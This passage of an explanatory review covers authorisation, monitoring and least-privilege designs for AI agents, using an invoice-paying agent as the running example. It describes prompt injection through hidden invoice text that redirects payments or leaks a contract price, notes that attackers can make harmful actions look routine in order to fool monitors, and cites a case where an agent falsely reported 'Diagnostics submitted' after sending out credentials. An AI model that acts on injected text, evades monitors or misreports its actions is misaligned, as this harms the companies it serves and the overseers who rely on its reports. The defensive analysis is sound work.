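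The design also leaves it partly unclear who writes the declaration. The agent submits its own manifest, but the security analysis assumes that manifests come from a trusted source. In practice, someone at the company would have to review each manifest before the system relied on it. AgenticOS is a conceptual design, and Zhao and colleagues report no tests of how well its layers work together.

An attacker who learns what a monitor accepts can try to make harmful actions look like ordinary work. Detection rates from tests with fixed attacks may overstate how often the monitor would catch such an attacker. This is another reason to keep strict limits on payees and amounts, which apply however plausible a payment looks.

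### False alarms when misconduct is rare

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if nearly all of an agent's actions are legitimate. Here is an invented example. The company's agents make 10,000 calls, of which 10 are off-purpose. A monitor catches 90% of the off-purpose calls and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

correct alarms = 0.90 × 10 = 9

false alarms = 0.05 × 9,990 = 499.5

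The monitor raises about 509 alarms, of which 9 are correct. The chance that any given alarm is correct is therefore about 1.8%. In general, if p is the share of calls that are off-purpose, d the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of legitimate calls it wrongly flags, then

P(off-purpose | alarm) = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

When p is very small, f matters much more than d. Catching all ten off-purpose calls would barely change the result, but reducing the false alarms would change it a great deal:

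| Legitimate calls wrongly flagged | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 500 | 9 | 1.8% |
| 1% | About 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.1% | About 10 | 9 | 47% |

The Microsoft monitor's false-alarm rate was higher still, at about 9%, though ordinary invoices are probably easier to judge than its test cases.

With a false-positive rate of 5%, automatic blocking would be a poor choice for most calls. The company would block about 500 legitimate actions to stop nine of the ten bad ones. Suppliers would complain about late payments, and the finance department would probably turn the monitor off.

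Asking a person about each alarm would avoid most wrong refusals, but someone would have to check all 509. Suppose each check costs €5 of staff time, or €2,545 in total. If the nine bad calls are payments of €150 each, catching them saves €1,350, which is less than the checks cost. At €4,800 each, catching them saves €43,200, and the checks are clearly worth the money. This assumes that the person looks properly at each case, but with 55 false alarms for every correct one, many people would start approving payments without reading them.

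Logging an alarm costs much less and doesn't delay any payments. The company could review the log once a week, look for patterns such as several alarms about the same supplier, and try to recover any money it didn't owe. That is reasonable for a €150 payment to a regular supplier, who will probably return it or deduct it from the next bill. It is a bad way to handle a large transfer to a stranger, because the money may be gone by the time anyone reads the log.

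Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction. They would let agents carry out low-risk actions automatically if people can reverse and audit them, but would require human confirmation for high-risk or irreversible ones. That confirmation also records who took responsibility.

The company could also increase the share of alarms that are correct by using the monitor only where off-purpose calls are more common. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 calls are unusually large or involve a new payee, and these include eight of the ten off-purpose calls. With the same accuracy, the monitor would raise about 32 alarms, few enough for a person to check carefully, and about seven would be correct. The monitor would not cover the other two off-purpose calls, so the token's limits would have to keep any losses from them small.

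### "Intended purpose" in the EU AI Act

European law also has a concept of declared purpose, although it serves a different function. The EU's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The provider is broadly the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, while a deployer is an organisation that uses it. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the purpose depends on what the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

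A system's intended purpose helps determine whether it is high-risk under the EU AI Act, and a high-risk classification brings extra duties for the provider and deployers. The Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment. The provider classifies the system, and national authorities supervise the classification. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists invoice processing among the common uses of agents in finance.

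Nannini and colleagues classify such an agent as high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness. The furniture company's agent is therefore probably not high-risk while it only pays suppliers. It could become high-risk if the company also used it to decide which private customers may pay in instalments.

Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. Forbidding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in its summary that human oversight doesn't change the classification either, because it doesn't change what the system is for.

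Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, criticise the concept of a declared purpose as too static for agents. They argue that the original developer cannot foresee an agent's intermediate actions because the agent works out its steps as it goes. They also argue that the division between provider and deployer breaks down when a company takes somebody else's model, builds an agent around it and connects it to a live database.

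The best reply is that the Act uses intended purpose to classify a system, and doesn't require every step to match it. A provider can know that an agent will process invoices without knowing which invoice it will open first. Osmond and Jego come close to accepting this elsewhere in their paper. They respond to the British data protection regulator's concern about agents with overly wide purposes by arguing that an agent's prompt and tools strictly limit what it can do. Prompt injection shows that a prompt is not a strict limit, but tools are a much firmer one. A provider that knows an agent's tools can foresee the kinds of action it might take.

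Under the Act, a deployer that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose may take on the provider's duties. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how to divide responsibility in such cases, so Osmond and Jego's complaint about unclear roles is still partly justified.

Nannini and colleagues agree that the Act covers agents, because it regulates what systems do rather than how developers build them. They advise providers to start with a full list of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. But they conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. A fixed purpose may therefore be enough to classify an agent, but its provider still has to track how its behaviour changes.

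The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and credit assessment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028, which the law firm CMS also gives. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification for comment in May 2026, but even a final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

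## Whether the right scope can be written before the work starts

The verifier, the gateway and the monitor all check an agent's actions against limits set earlier, so none of them can correct a mistake in those limits. Suppose the furniture company orders hinges from a new supplier. The sub-agent can't pay the invoice because the supplier isn't on the list of payees. The finance manager, who has already received a reminder, signs a new delegation with no condition on payees. The supplier gets paid, but from then on hidden text in an invoice can make the sub-agent send money to any account.

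A scope written in advance can be broad enough to permit harm or so narrow that it blocks work until somebody widens it. Surapani and colleagues consider this problem harder for agents than for other software, because people value agents for their flexibility. Developers are therefore tempted to give an agent a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) argues that some vagueness is unavoidable, since people give short instructions and leave the agent to work out the steps. However, much about a job like paying invoices is known in advance, including the suppliers and roughly what they charge.

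### A correct check of a mistaken rule

Even a limit that is easy to state can go wrong when somebody writes it down. Suppose the company wants an agent to email payment summaries to its own staff, whose addresses end in @example.com. Someone copies the condition from the email example in UCAN's delegation specification:

```json
["any", ".to", ["like", ".", "*@example.com"]]
```

Because `any` needs only one match, the verifier correctly accepts a message to which hidden text has added an outsider. The rewritten rule uses `all`:

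```json
["all", ".to", ["like", ".", "*@example.com"]]
```

That still leaves people in the `cc` field, because a UCAN policy doesn't restrict arguments it doesn't mention. A further condition covers them:

```json
["or", [
  ["==", ".cc?", null],
  ["all", ".cc", ["like", ".", "*@example.com"]]
]]
```

The first alternative accepts messages without a `cc` field, which `all` would otherwise reject. Here is how the specification's rules treat five messages. Bob works for the company, and Carol, at elsewhere.example.com, does not.

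| Recipients | `any` | `all` | `all`, with the `cc` condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Carol | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Bob and Carol | Accepted | Refused | Refused |
| Bob, with Carol in `cc` | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |
| One entry containing Carol's address, a comma and Bob's address | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

Testing the rule with only Bob or only Carol would not reveal the mistake. The last message passes every version because the asterisk matches any text, including a comma and another address. That message would do harm only if the mail service split the entry into two recipients. Listing the staff's exact addresses would prevent that, but somebody would have to update the list whenever a person joined or left.

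### Limits that people write

Traditionally, someone who knows the job goes through the agent's tools, decides which actions it needs, and sets conditions on the risky arguments. AGENTCAP's test results show that this can work well when the policy's author has a full description of the tasks. Its policies still had errors at first. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao had to correct their banking policy after their analysis program found conflicting rules like those in the customer-service policy.

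Developers of commercial products often request more permissions than their products need. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the permissions that connectors for ChatGPT and Claude requested with those their features needed, and found six connectors that requested too many. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested access to 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra operations included changing and deleting emails, although the connector could only be used to read them. The companies may have changed these connectors since 2025.

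### Limits that a model writes for each task

A person can't write a new policy for every request, but a language model can. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system that does this. Suppose the finance manager asks an agent to pay the invoices in today's mail from the screw supplier. Progent would proceed as follows:

1. A model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a first policy. It might allow the agent to search today's mail from that supplier and nothing else.
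2. Ordinary code checks each tool call and blocks any that no rule allows.
3. After a call, the model decides whether the policy might need to change. It makes this decision without seeing the call's result, which could contain an attack.
4. If a change might be necessary, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy, such as one that allows a payment of €150 to the screw supplier.
5. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can all be true, compares the two policies. A narrower policy takes effect at once. A policy that allows anything new needs approval.

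If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Unlike UCAN, Progent needs this comparison, because the first policy is often too small to finish the job and has to grow.

Shi and colleagues tested GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer on AgentDojo, automatically approving every policy expansion to imitate a careless user. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. When they kept the first policy throughout, the rate was 2.5%, so most of the protection came from a policy written before the agent had read anything untrustworthy. With a careful human approver the rate fell to zero, but the test assumed that the approver would recognise and reject an attacker's address. Only 6% of the policy updates were expansions. Attacks aimed at the policy writer, such as text telling it to allow all tools, raised the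 attack success rate only slightly.

The main doubt about Progent is how much legitimate work it blocks. Shi and colleagues found that it largely preserved the agent's usefulness, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao got a worse result when they ran it against AGENTCAP on AgentDojo with GPT-4o:

| Share of users' tasks completed | Progent | AGENTCAP |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 68.04% | 78.35% |
| Under attack | 59.64% | 74.88% |

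Under attack, Progent completed fewer tasks than an agent with no defence. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao explain that Progent's policies often allow only the argument values that the model predicted from the request. If an invoice turns out to be for €162 but the policy allows only €150, the payment fails. AGENTCAP accepts any value that a trusted source supports for a protected argument.

The explanation is plausible, but AGENTCAP's creators ran the comparison, and each figure comes from one run. AGENTCAP also started with hand-written policies, while Progent had to produce its own during the work. The comparison therefore favours careful preparation, which a company can do for invoices but not for an assistant that might receive any request. Attacks succeeded about 5% of the time against each system. That is higher than Progent's own figure of 1.0%, perhaps partly because Kabbinamakki Suresh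 and Gao restored two attacks that Shi and colleagues had left out. In those attacks, the agent is tricked into picking a different but legitimate hotel, which Progent doesn't try to prevent.

### The smallest sufficient permissions

MiniScope takes the job of choosing permissions away from the model. It starts from a service's published list of OAuth scopes and the operations each one allows, and places a scope above another if it allows everything the other does and more. The agent then submits a plan of the calls it wants to make. A solver chooses a set of scopes that covers every call at the lowest total cost:

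minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v)

Here x(v) is 1 if the set includes scope v and 0 otherwise, and cost(v) is the number of operations that v allows. Suppose the plan is to read a bill and create a payment. One scope allows four operations on bills, another allows three on payments, and a third allows all twenty operations on the account. The solver picks the first two, which allow 7 operations in total instead of 20. MiniScope then prompts the user to allow these scopes once, for the session or always, or to refuse. A checker outside the model stops any call that the user hasn't allowed.

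Zhu and colleagues tested this on invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. MiniScope added 1–6% to the time a task took. When language models chose the scopes instead, commercial models matched the solver's choice for 70–83% of requests and open models for 20–34%. The models did worst where scopes overlapped. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. The evaluation measured permissions, speed and the number of confirmations, but not how many attacks the system stops.

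A scope for creating payments would not stop the attack on the furniture company, because it covers every payee. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and kept the permissions coarse to avoid overwhelming users with questions. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) traces the weakness to OAuth itself, whose scopes cover a type of operation rather than the specific one a task requires, such as a payment of a given amount to a given payee. The paper's alternative, PAuth, derives those details from the wording of the task. Surapani and colleagues warn that the wording can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended.

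There may also be no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For about 30–33% of the tasks Xu built from Microsoft's table, and 3.2% of those built from Google's groups of related operations, at least two sets of permissions were sufficient, neither contained the other, and neither could be made smaller and still suffice. For example, to read a project's details in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, an agent can have either a permission covering 286 operations, some of which change data, or a read-only one covering 565. The first ranks better under MiniScope's cost formula, but a company more worried about damage than leaks would want the second.

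These percentages show that "least privilege" sometimes requires deciding which risk matters more, but not how often real agents face such a choice, since Xu generated the tasks from the tables. Six frontier models didn't make that decision reliably. Given a list of options, they almost always chose a set that couldn't be made smaller, but in 22.1% of cases another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

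### Observing the agent first

A company could also base the scope on a trial run of the task. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, calls this scope discovery. The agent first performs the task in a sandbox, a test environment with no access to real resources. The system records everything the agent tries to use and turns the record into a draft scope. The user then reads a plain-language summary and signs only the parts they approve. If the agent later needs something else, the user can sign an extra receipt for that one action.

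The argument for drafting the scope from a trial run is that people can't specify an agent's scope accurately until they understand how it behaves. A trial run seems a good way to find forgotten steps, such as looking up a purchase order before paying, but it covers only the situations tested. If every test invoice is correct, the agent never tries to contact a supplier about faulty goods, so the draft scope omits that action. If a test invoice contains hidden instructions, the draft scope may include the attacker's account, and the user has to notice it. Nelson's draft describes a protocol and expires on 15 December 2026 unless someone renews it.

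All four methods have trouble with a payee that nobody expected:

| Method | Payment to an account that nobody anticipated |
|---|---|
| A person writes the limits | Refused until somebody adds the account |
| Progent | Needs approval, unless the first policy left the payee open |
| MiniScope | Allowed, if the user has granted the scope for payments |
| Scope discovery | Refused until the user signs an extra receipt |

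The result is the same whether the account belongs to the new hinge supplier or to an attacker. To find out which, someone has to look at the purchase order or call the supplier.

### Asking at the boundary

Instead of trying to settle every case in advance, a company can decide in advance when the agent should stop and ask. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, define a delegation envelope as the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. If A is the set of all available actions, the envelope D is

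D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

The four conditions are that the action fits the meaning of the task (σ), rests on acceptable evidence (ε), follows the permitted procedure (π) and is within the agent's authority (ι). For the invoice agent, this might mean that the payment settles a real invoice, the account number comes from the company's supplier list, somebody has confirmed the delivery, and the amount does not exceed €200.

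The agent acts on its own inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and outside it either refers the matter to someone else or does nothing. In Armesto and Kolb's example, an agent rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It should ask about an increase close to that limit and must not change an international trip without approval.

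The formula doesn't define the boundary, though. An action either meets all four conditions or fails at least one, and a fare increase of $195 meets them. A second version comes closer to solving this. It allows an action only if the probability that all four conditions hold is high enough for the risk:

Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)] ≥ α(R(a))

R(a) is how serious action a is, and the required probability α never falls as R(a) rises. The agent could then ask whenever the probability is just below α, but someone still has to estimate that probability. Armesto and Kolb's framework is conceptual, and they did no experiments.

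The furniture company could more simply set two limits. The signed delegation would allow payments of up to €500, and a gateway would hold any payment over €200 until the finance manager approved it. The manager could approve a €350 payment without signing a new delegation, and a careless approval could never cost more than €500.

### When models act and when they ask

If the company leaves the decision to the agent, it relies on the model to judge when to ask for permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests this judgment with 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. If an invoice has no account number, the agent should request it, but if the number has changed, the agent should get permission before using it.

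The benchmark includes 48 matched pairs of scenarios. The scenarios in each pair are meant to differ in only one respect: whether the user asked for the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo it, or who will see the result. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files. The agent moves a file to the trash, where it stays for 30 days, in one scenario and deletes it permanently in the other.

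Three computer science students labelled the scenarios. They agreed only moderately on whether the agent should act at all, scoring 0.543 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At least two students chose the same label for 149 scenarios: act in 69, ask for permission in 71, request a fact in eight and refuse in one. The labels are therefore a rough guide to what people want, and some scenarios may have no right answer.

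Ten models agreed with the majority label in 50.6% to 73.4% of scenarios. This agreement score is a poor measure of judgement. A crude rule Pochampally wrote to look for risky words and missing-information phrases scored 69.1%, better than eight of the models, although its decision differed between the two scenarios in only nine of the 48 pairs. The models acted 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user hadn't requested the action. Making an action irreversible had a smaller effect, between 17 and 63 points, and some of those pairs accidentally changed other details.

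All ten models also asked the user less often when they did the work themselves than when they judged a proposed action. Pochampally tested this by giving them 48 of the scenarios as tasks with simulated tools, including a way to ask the user. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgements but in 4.2% of its attempts at the tasks. Several things changed between the two tests, including whether the model saw a proposed action, so the cause is unclear. Still, an agent that gives cautious answers in a questionnaire may be less cautious when it has access to a company's bank account.

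The three models that Pochampally tested did much better when a written policy determined the answer. They scored between 97.3% and 100%, and their only errors were unnecessary questions. This is a strong reason to write the boundary down, even if the agent works out the steps inside it. A rule clear enough for a model to follow this well is often clear enough for a gateway to enforce, and hidden text can't change how the gateway applies it.

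### The cost of frequent approvals

Asking is useful only if people answer with care. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of requests to an agent that uses Gmail. The simulated users had to confirm 18% to 60% of the requests, depending on how cautious they were. A security-conscious user had to confirm about a quarter as often as under a system that asked about each operation separately. No real people took part, so the simulation doesn't show how soon someone would lose patience and choose "Always allow". That choice stops the questions by making the grant permanent, which is what caused the finance manager's problem with the hinges.

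Progent's 6% looks much lower, but it is a share of policy updates, not of requests, so the two figures aren't comparable.

Constant supervision can also cancel the benefit of using an agent. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 Reddit posts from communities that discuss AI agents and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way its user hadn't expected. One user reported watching most of an agent's actions and spending several times longer on the job than it would have taken by hand. People are more likely to post about bad experiences, so these numbers don't measure how common such failures are.

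Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. This is a problem for any system that relies on approval as its last defence. If the finance manager sees only that the agent wants to create a payment, a request caused by an attack looks the same as any other. A better approval prompt would show the new account number beside the one on file.

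The wording of the question also affects whether the agent goes ahead. When an agent in Pochampally's tests asked a simple permission question, it went ahead after a plain "yes" 97.5% of the time. When it asked about timing, it went ahead only a third of the time, because "yes" didn't answer the question. This suggests that the gateway's question should specify a single payment, including the payee and amount, so that the manager's "yes" can't mean anything else.

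## Harm from actions that are each permitted

A manager who approves one exact payment and a verifier that checks one invocation both judge a single action, but some harm arises only from several actions together. Suppose the furniture company also wants its invoice agent to answer suppliers' questions. One delegation lets the agent read the supplier files, and another lets it email any supplier on the company's list. The varnish supplier's file contains a confidential contract price of €31 a litre. A rival varnish maker, which already sells the company wood stain, hides a sentence in an invoice asking what the company pays for varnish. The agent then makes two requests:

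| Request | What the verifier checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the varnish supplier's contract | The file is in the supplier folder | Accepted |
| Email the price to the rival | The recipient is on the supplier list | Accepted |

Both decisions are correct, and the company has disclosed a confidential price to a competitor.

### Whether the single call is the right unit to check

The file server has no information about the email, and the mail service has no record of what the agent read. Inspecting the email's text wouldn't reveal the source of its information, because "Varnish costs about €31 a litre" could come from the contract or from a public catalogue, and the invocation would be identical. A checker that has only the invocation and its chain must treat both cases alike, so it either blocks a harmless email or allows the disclosure. *PolicyGuard* (2026) proves this for any checker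 limited to the pending call. Of 43 airline requirements it examines, 29 depend on earlier dialogue or tool results.

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) argues that the missing layer for agents is a deterministic check on each action before it runs. Such a check is simple and repeatable, yet many agents lack one. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, reply that the plan should be checked instead. For example, an agent could produce a report by processing approved records on the company's own computers or by sending them to an outside analysis service. Permissions that exactly fit the second plan are still excessive, because the first produces the report without disclosing the records.

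These positions are compatible. A per-call check stops the payment to an unknown account, but only a record of earlier steps can show that the agent read a confidential file before sending the email.

### What the record has to contain

The simplest useful record is a flag on each agent that has read something confidential. The mail service could then refuse to send a flagged agent's messages to outsiders. This would stop the disclosure, but it would also block an email about a late delivery that the agent sent an hour after reading the contract.

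A more precise record follows the data. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, attach a label to every stored value. When an operation combines two values with sensitivities s₁ and s₂, the result normally gets the higher one:

s = max(s₁, s₂)

In one example, an agent may make one attempt to send Alice a summary containing the public fields of a private report. The agent chooses stored values by reference, so it cannot pass off the private report as the summary. The monitor checks the summary's label and origin, the recipient, and whether the agent has already made its attempt. *ChainCaps* (2026) similarly applies UCAN's principle of attenuation to data. A value may lose authority as it passes from tool to tool but can never gain authority that its sources lacked.

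Both methods depend on correct declarations. If Agenra's summarising tool leaves a secret in the text, the text will still be labelled "Public". An agent's reply to a supplier is also harder to label than a fixed report, because anything the model has read may influence its wording.

Rules that depend on history are also harder to maintain. Suppose an agent has a permission to pay the sandpaper supplier once, followed by a permission to pay the screw supplier once, and somebody widens the first to cover either supplier. If the agent pays for screws first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer pay for sandpaper, but it can pay for screws again. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues built a checker for such revisions and tested it on 51 they had written themselves. It approved all 21 that preserved the existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. A revision that preserves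 existing workflows can still be unsafe. For example, raising a limit from one email to two breaks no workflow but lets the agent send an extra email.

### Policies on paths

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a general definition of a rule that takes earlier steps into account. A policy is a function

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent, P is the sequence of steps it has taken so far, s\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. Each step in P includes its type, input and output. The result is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision.

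Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action. A UCAN policy also checks the action's arguments, but it doesn't use P or Σ.

One of the paper's example policies applies to messages sent outside the organisation. It divides the sensitivity of the most sensitive data the agent has touched by the highest possible sensitivity. If the company rated the varnish contract 3 out of 4, the email to the rival would score 0.75. If the agent had read only material rated 0, the same email would score 0. Another policy uses Σ to keep two kinds of data apart, even when different agents handle them. A policy engine combines the scores from all the policies:

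v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

Depending on v, the engine allows the action, pauses it for a correction or human approval, or ends the task.

The engine should need little computation, because it can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far, instead of rereading the whole path. The other drawbacks are larger. Every action has to pass through the engine, and Kaptein and colleagues advise blocking all agents if it fails. The engine's log contains the sensitive data it is meant to protect. Nobody has calibrated the scores against real violations, so 0.75 is a severity rating rather than a true probability. Small scores also accumulate. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65, which might block an action that no single policy would. The paper is conceptual, with no experiments, and two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, the company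 behind its reference implementation.

*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) tests a history-based check. In a constructed workload of 500 individually valid requests, a checker with no memory of earlier requests approved all 500, while Fernandez's protocol let the agent carry out only two on its own. This shows that history can change the decision, but not that the other 498 requests were harmful. An earlier version of the protocol also refused legitimate actions because the agent had done a lot of unrelated, harmless work. Fernandez fixed this by counting each kind of activity separately.

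A path check can also miss a harmful combination that its designers didn't anticipate. In a case from *SciTrace* (2026), three queries together linked employees' identities, research and pay. The system's path-level checker gave the sequence a risk score of zero, because its designers had tuned it for dangerous work in the physical sciences.

### The authorization-execution gap

*The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as the difference between what someone means to authorise and what the agent ends up doing. The paper traces the gap to incomplete instructions, outside content that redirects the agent, and limits that get lost as work passes between agents or tools.

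In the paper's example of lost limits, Alice asks for an economy flight to Boston tomorrow morning for under $250. A planning agent chooses an 8:00 flight, and a ranking agent picks an economy ticket listed at $235. A booking service then adds $28 in taxes and seat fees, checking only that seats are available and the payment goes through. Alice pays $263, which is over her limit, although each step passed the checks of the program that performed it.

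A UCAN chain would solve part of this problem by carrying Alice's limit through to the final invocation. But the verifier would accept an invocation containing the listed fare of $235, and the booking service could still add the $28 afterwards, so somebody has to compare the limit with the final charge.

Wu and colleagues propose checks when the agent interprets the instruction, when outside content enters its decisions, before each action, before it saves anything permanently, and when it hands work to another agent. The last check would recombine the separate pieces and compare them with the original limits. Their position paper doesn't test whether these checks work.

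### Checking the result as well as the call

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces EffectMatch, a system that compares an action's lasting results with the approved results. In the paper's example, an application approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The agent sends the correct database command, but an automatic rule in the database also creates a notification that nobody approved. The command reports success, so checking the call doesn't reveal the problem.

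EffectMatch would handle the invoice as follows:

1. Before the command runs, the application states which changes it approves. The agent has no part in this.
2. The database makes the changes provisionally, and EffectMatch records all of them, including the notification.
3. If the changes match the approved ones exactly, EffectMatch makes them permanent. Otherwise it cancels them all.
4. It saves the decision, so that later steps don't treat a cancelled change as a success.

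The researchers tested EffectMatch by introducing faults. For 15 tasks, they worked out the correct result in advance from the request, the initial data and the business rules. EffectMatch rejected all 144 wrong results and accepted every correct one. A rule that checked only the visible command accepted all 27 wrong results on the three tasks that used a database.

A larger test ran 206 tasks three times each, or 618 runs per row:

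| Runs | No check | Cancel after a tool error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault: correct results saved | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| A change left out: wrong results saved | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| A change repeated: wrong results saved | 138 | 138 | 0 |

The zeros are weaker evidence than they appear, because the tests counted a result as wrong when it differed from the approved one, and EffectMatch checks for exactly that difference. In the larger test, the approved results also came from earlier correct runs, which a company wouldn't have for new work. The first column is more informative because it shows how often a workflow without this check would save a wrong result after such a fault.

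Another test shows why better judgement before execution cannot replace a check afterwards. It used 38 pairs of cases that looked identical before execution, but one case in each pair had a hidden side effect, so no reviewer with the same information could have told the two apart. GPT-5.6 Sol approved both cases in eight pairs and withheld approval from both in the other 30, so it allowed eight hidden side effects and held up 30 harmless actions.

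EffectMatch added about a millisecond to a typical business task, and about 15 milliseconds when it also verified a database's configuration. In 54 runs with live agents, 51 initially saved the correct result, and the other three did so after the researchers fixed the integration.

EffectMatch's main limitation is that many outside services cannot hold a change for inspection. It could detect a wrong amount after a bank transfer and stop the agent from marking the invoice as paid, but it couldn't recover the money. It also wouldn't stop the email about varnish prices if the company had approved "one email to a supplier" without specifying the text.

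### Effects that involve no tool call

An agent can also do harm through what it tells people. In a case from *ASEval* (2026), an agent reported "Diagnostics submitted" after its tool calls had sent login credentials to an outside server. A gateway might have stopped the transfer, but it wouldn't normally check the report. Similarly, the invoice agent could report that a supplier has changed banks and so lead the finance manager to make a payment personally.

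An agent's true answer can do harm if the wrong people read it. The Cloud Security Alliance notes in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* that systems check access when an agent retrieves data but not when its answer appears in a shared channel. If the finance manager asks for the varnish price in a channel that includes an outside contractor, the contractor can see the price too.

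The company could treat posting an answer as an action and have the gateway check who can read the channel. Checking whether the answer is true is harder. For payments, the manager could rely on the payment service's records instead of the agent's summary.

### Separating the powers

Advocates of capabilities have a simpler way to prevent the varnish email, which is never to let the same agent both read the supplier files and send emails. AGENTCAP can enforce this separation within a session, but the company can also achieve it just by choosing which delegations to sign. *Unsafe Only in Combination* identifies three elements in this kind of attack: untrusted text, private data and a way to send messages out. The company could therefore also keep the agent that reads contracts away from incoming invoices.

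Separating the powers works only if the agents can't pass the secret along. *AuthorityLens* (2026) measures authority by the smallest groups of agents that can bring about an outcome. Splitting the powers means that disclosing the varnish price takes two agents instead of one. But if the reading agent can send the emailing agent any text, that text can carry hidden instructions. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) therefore looks for powers that connected agents could combine, whether because they cooperate deliberately, an attacker compromises them, or their work is badly organised.

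In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how well different checks detect such combinations. They split protected records among several agents so that no piece revealed the whole, then had another agent propose sending the reassembled record somewhere. Checking each piece separately allowed 413 of 480 prohibited actions, while checking the pieces together allowed none. Under either method, 459 of 480 authorised actions were completed. This is strong evidence that the check needs the combined information, but the researchers built the cases to show the problem. When models wrote their own messages from assigned pieces, the prohibited record reappeared in only three of 60 cases.

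The combined check also has to identify which pieces belong to the same record. When the researchers spread a record across 15 of 16 agents, the checker couldn't identify it in 19 of 168 cases, although every piece was available. It allowed those actions because blocking everything it couldn't identify might also have stopped authorised work.

Limiting each agent doesn't limit the group either. Wei and Xiong note that two agents with permission for one purchase each will make two purchases. In Fernandez's tests, N agents working on the same resource got 2N approvals, because the protocol counted each agent separately.

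### Fresh agents and short-lived grants

The company could also start a new agent with a new key for each task. An agent that answers a question about wood stain would then have no memory of the varnish contract. A new key alone isn't enough, because an agent that kept the previous agent's memory could still disclose the price. Old approvals should not carry over either. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines systems that remember what a user has approved. If such a system stores only the tool's name, approval for one email can later cover an attacker's email.

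Grants can be even shorter, lasting for a single step. *CreepScope* (2026) compares these "leases" with full access, one set of permissions for the whole task, and permissions that accumulate as the agent needs them. With a lease, the agent would lose the right to read files before it gained the right to send email. This limits what a hijacked agent can do at any moment, but it wouldn't stop the disclosure, because the agent would still have the price in its context when it wrote the email.

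These measures are enough for paying invoices, because the sub-agent needs the payee, the amount and the order number, but not the contracts. They also work for reminders about late deliveries, if the emailing agent can only choose an order number and one of several fixed messages. A UCAN policy can check both fields, and neither can contain a price.

Some tasks require an agent to both read contracts and send email, but the grant can still be narrow. To question a bill with the varnish supplier, for example, an agent has to read the supplier's contract and email the supplier. The company could start a fresh agent that can read only that contract and email only that supplier's address. Disclosing the price would then do no harm, because the supplier already knows it.

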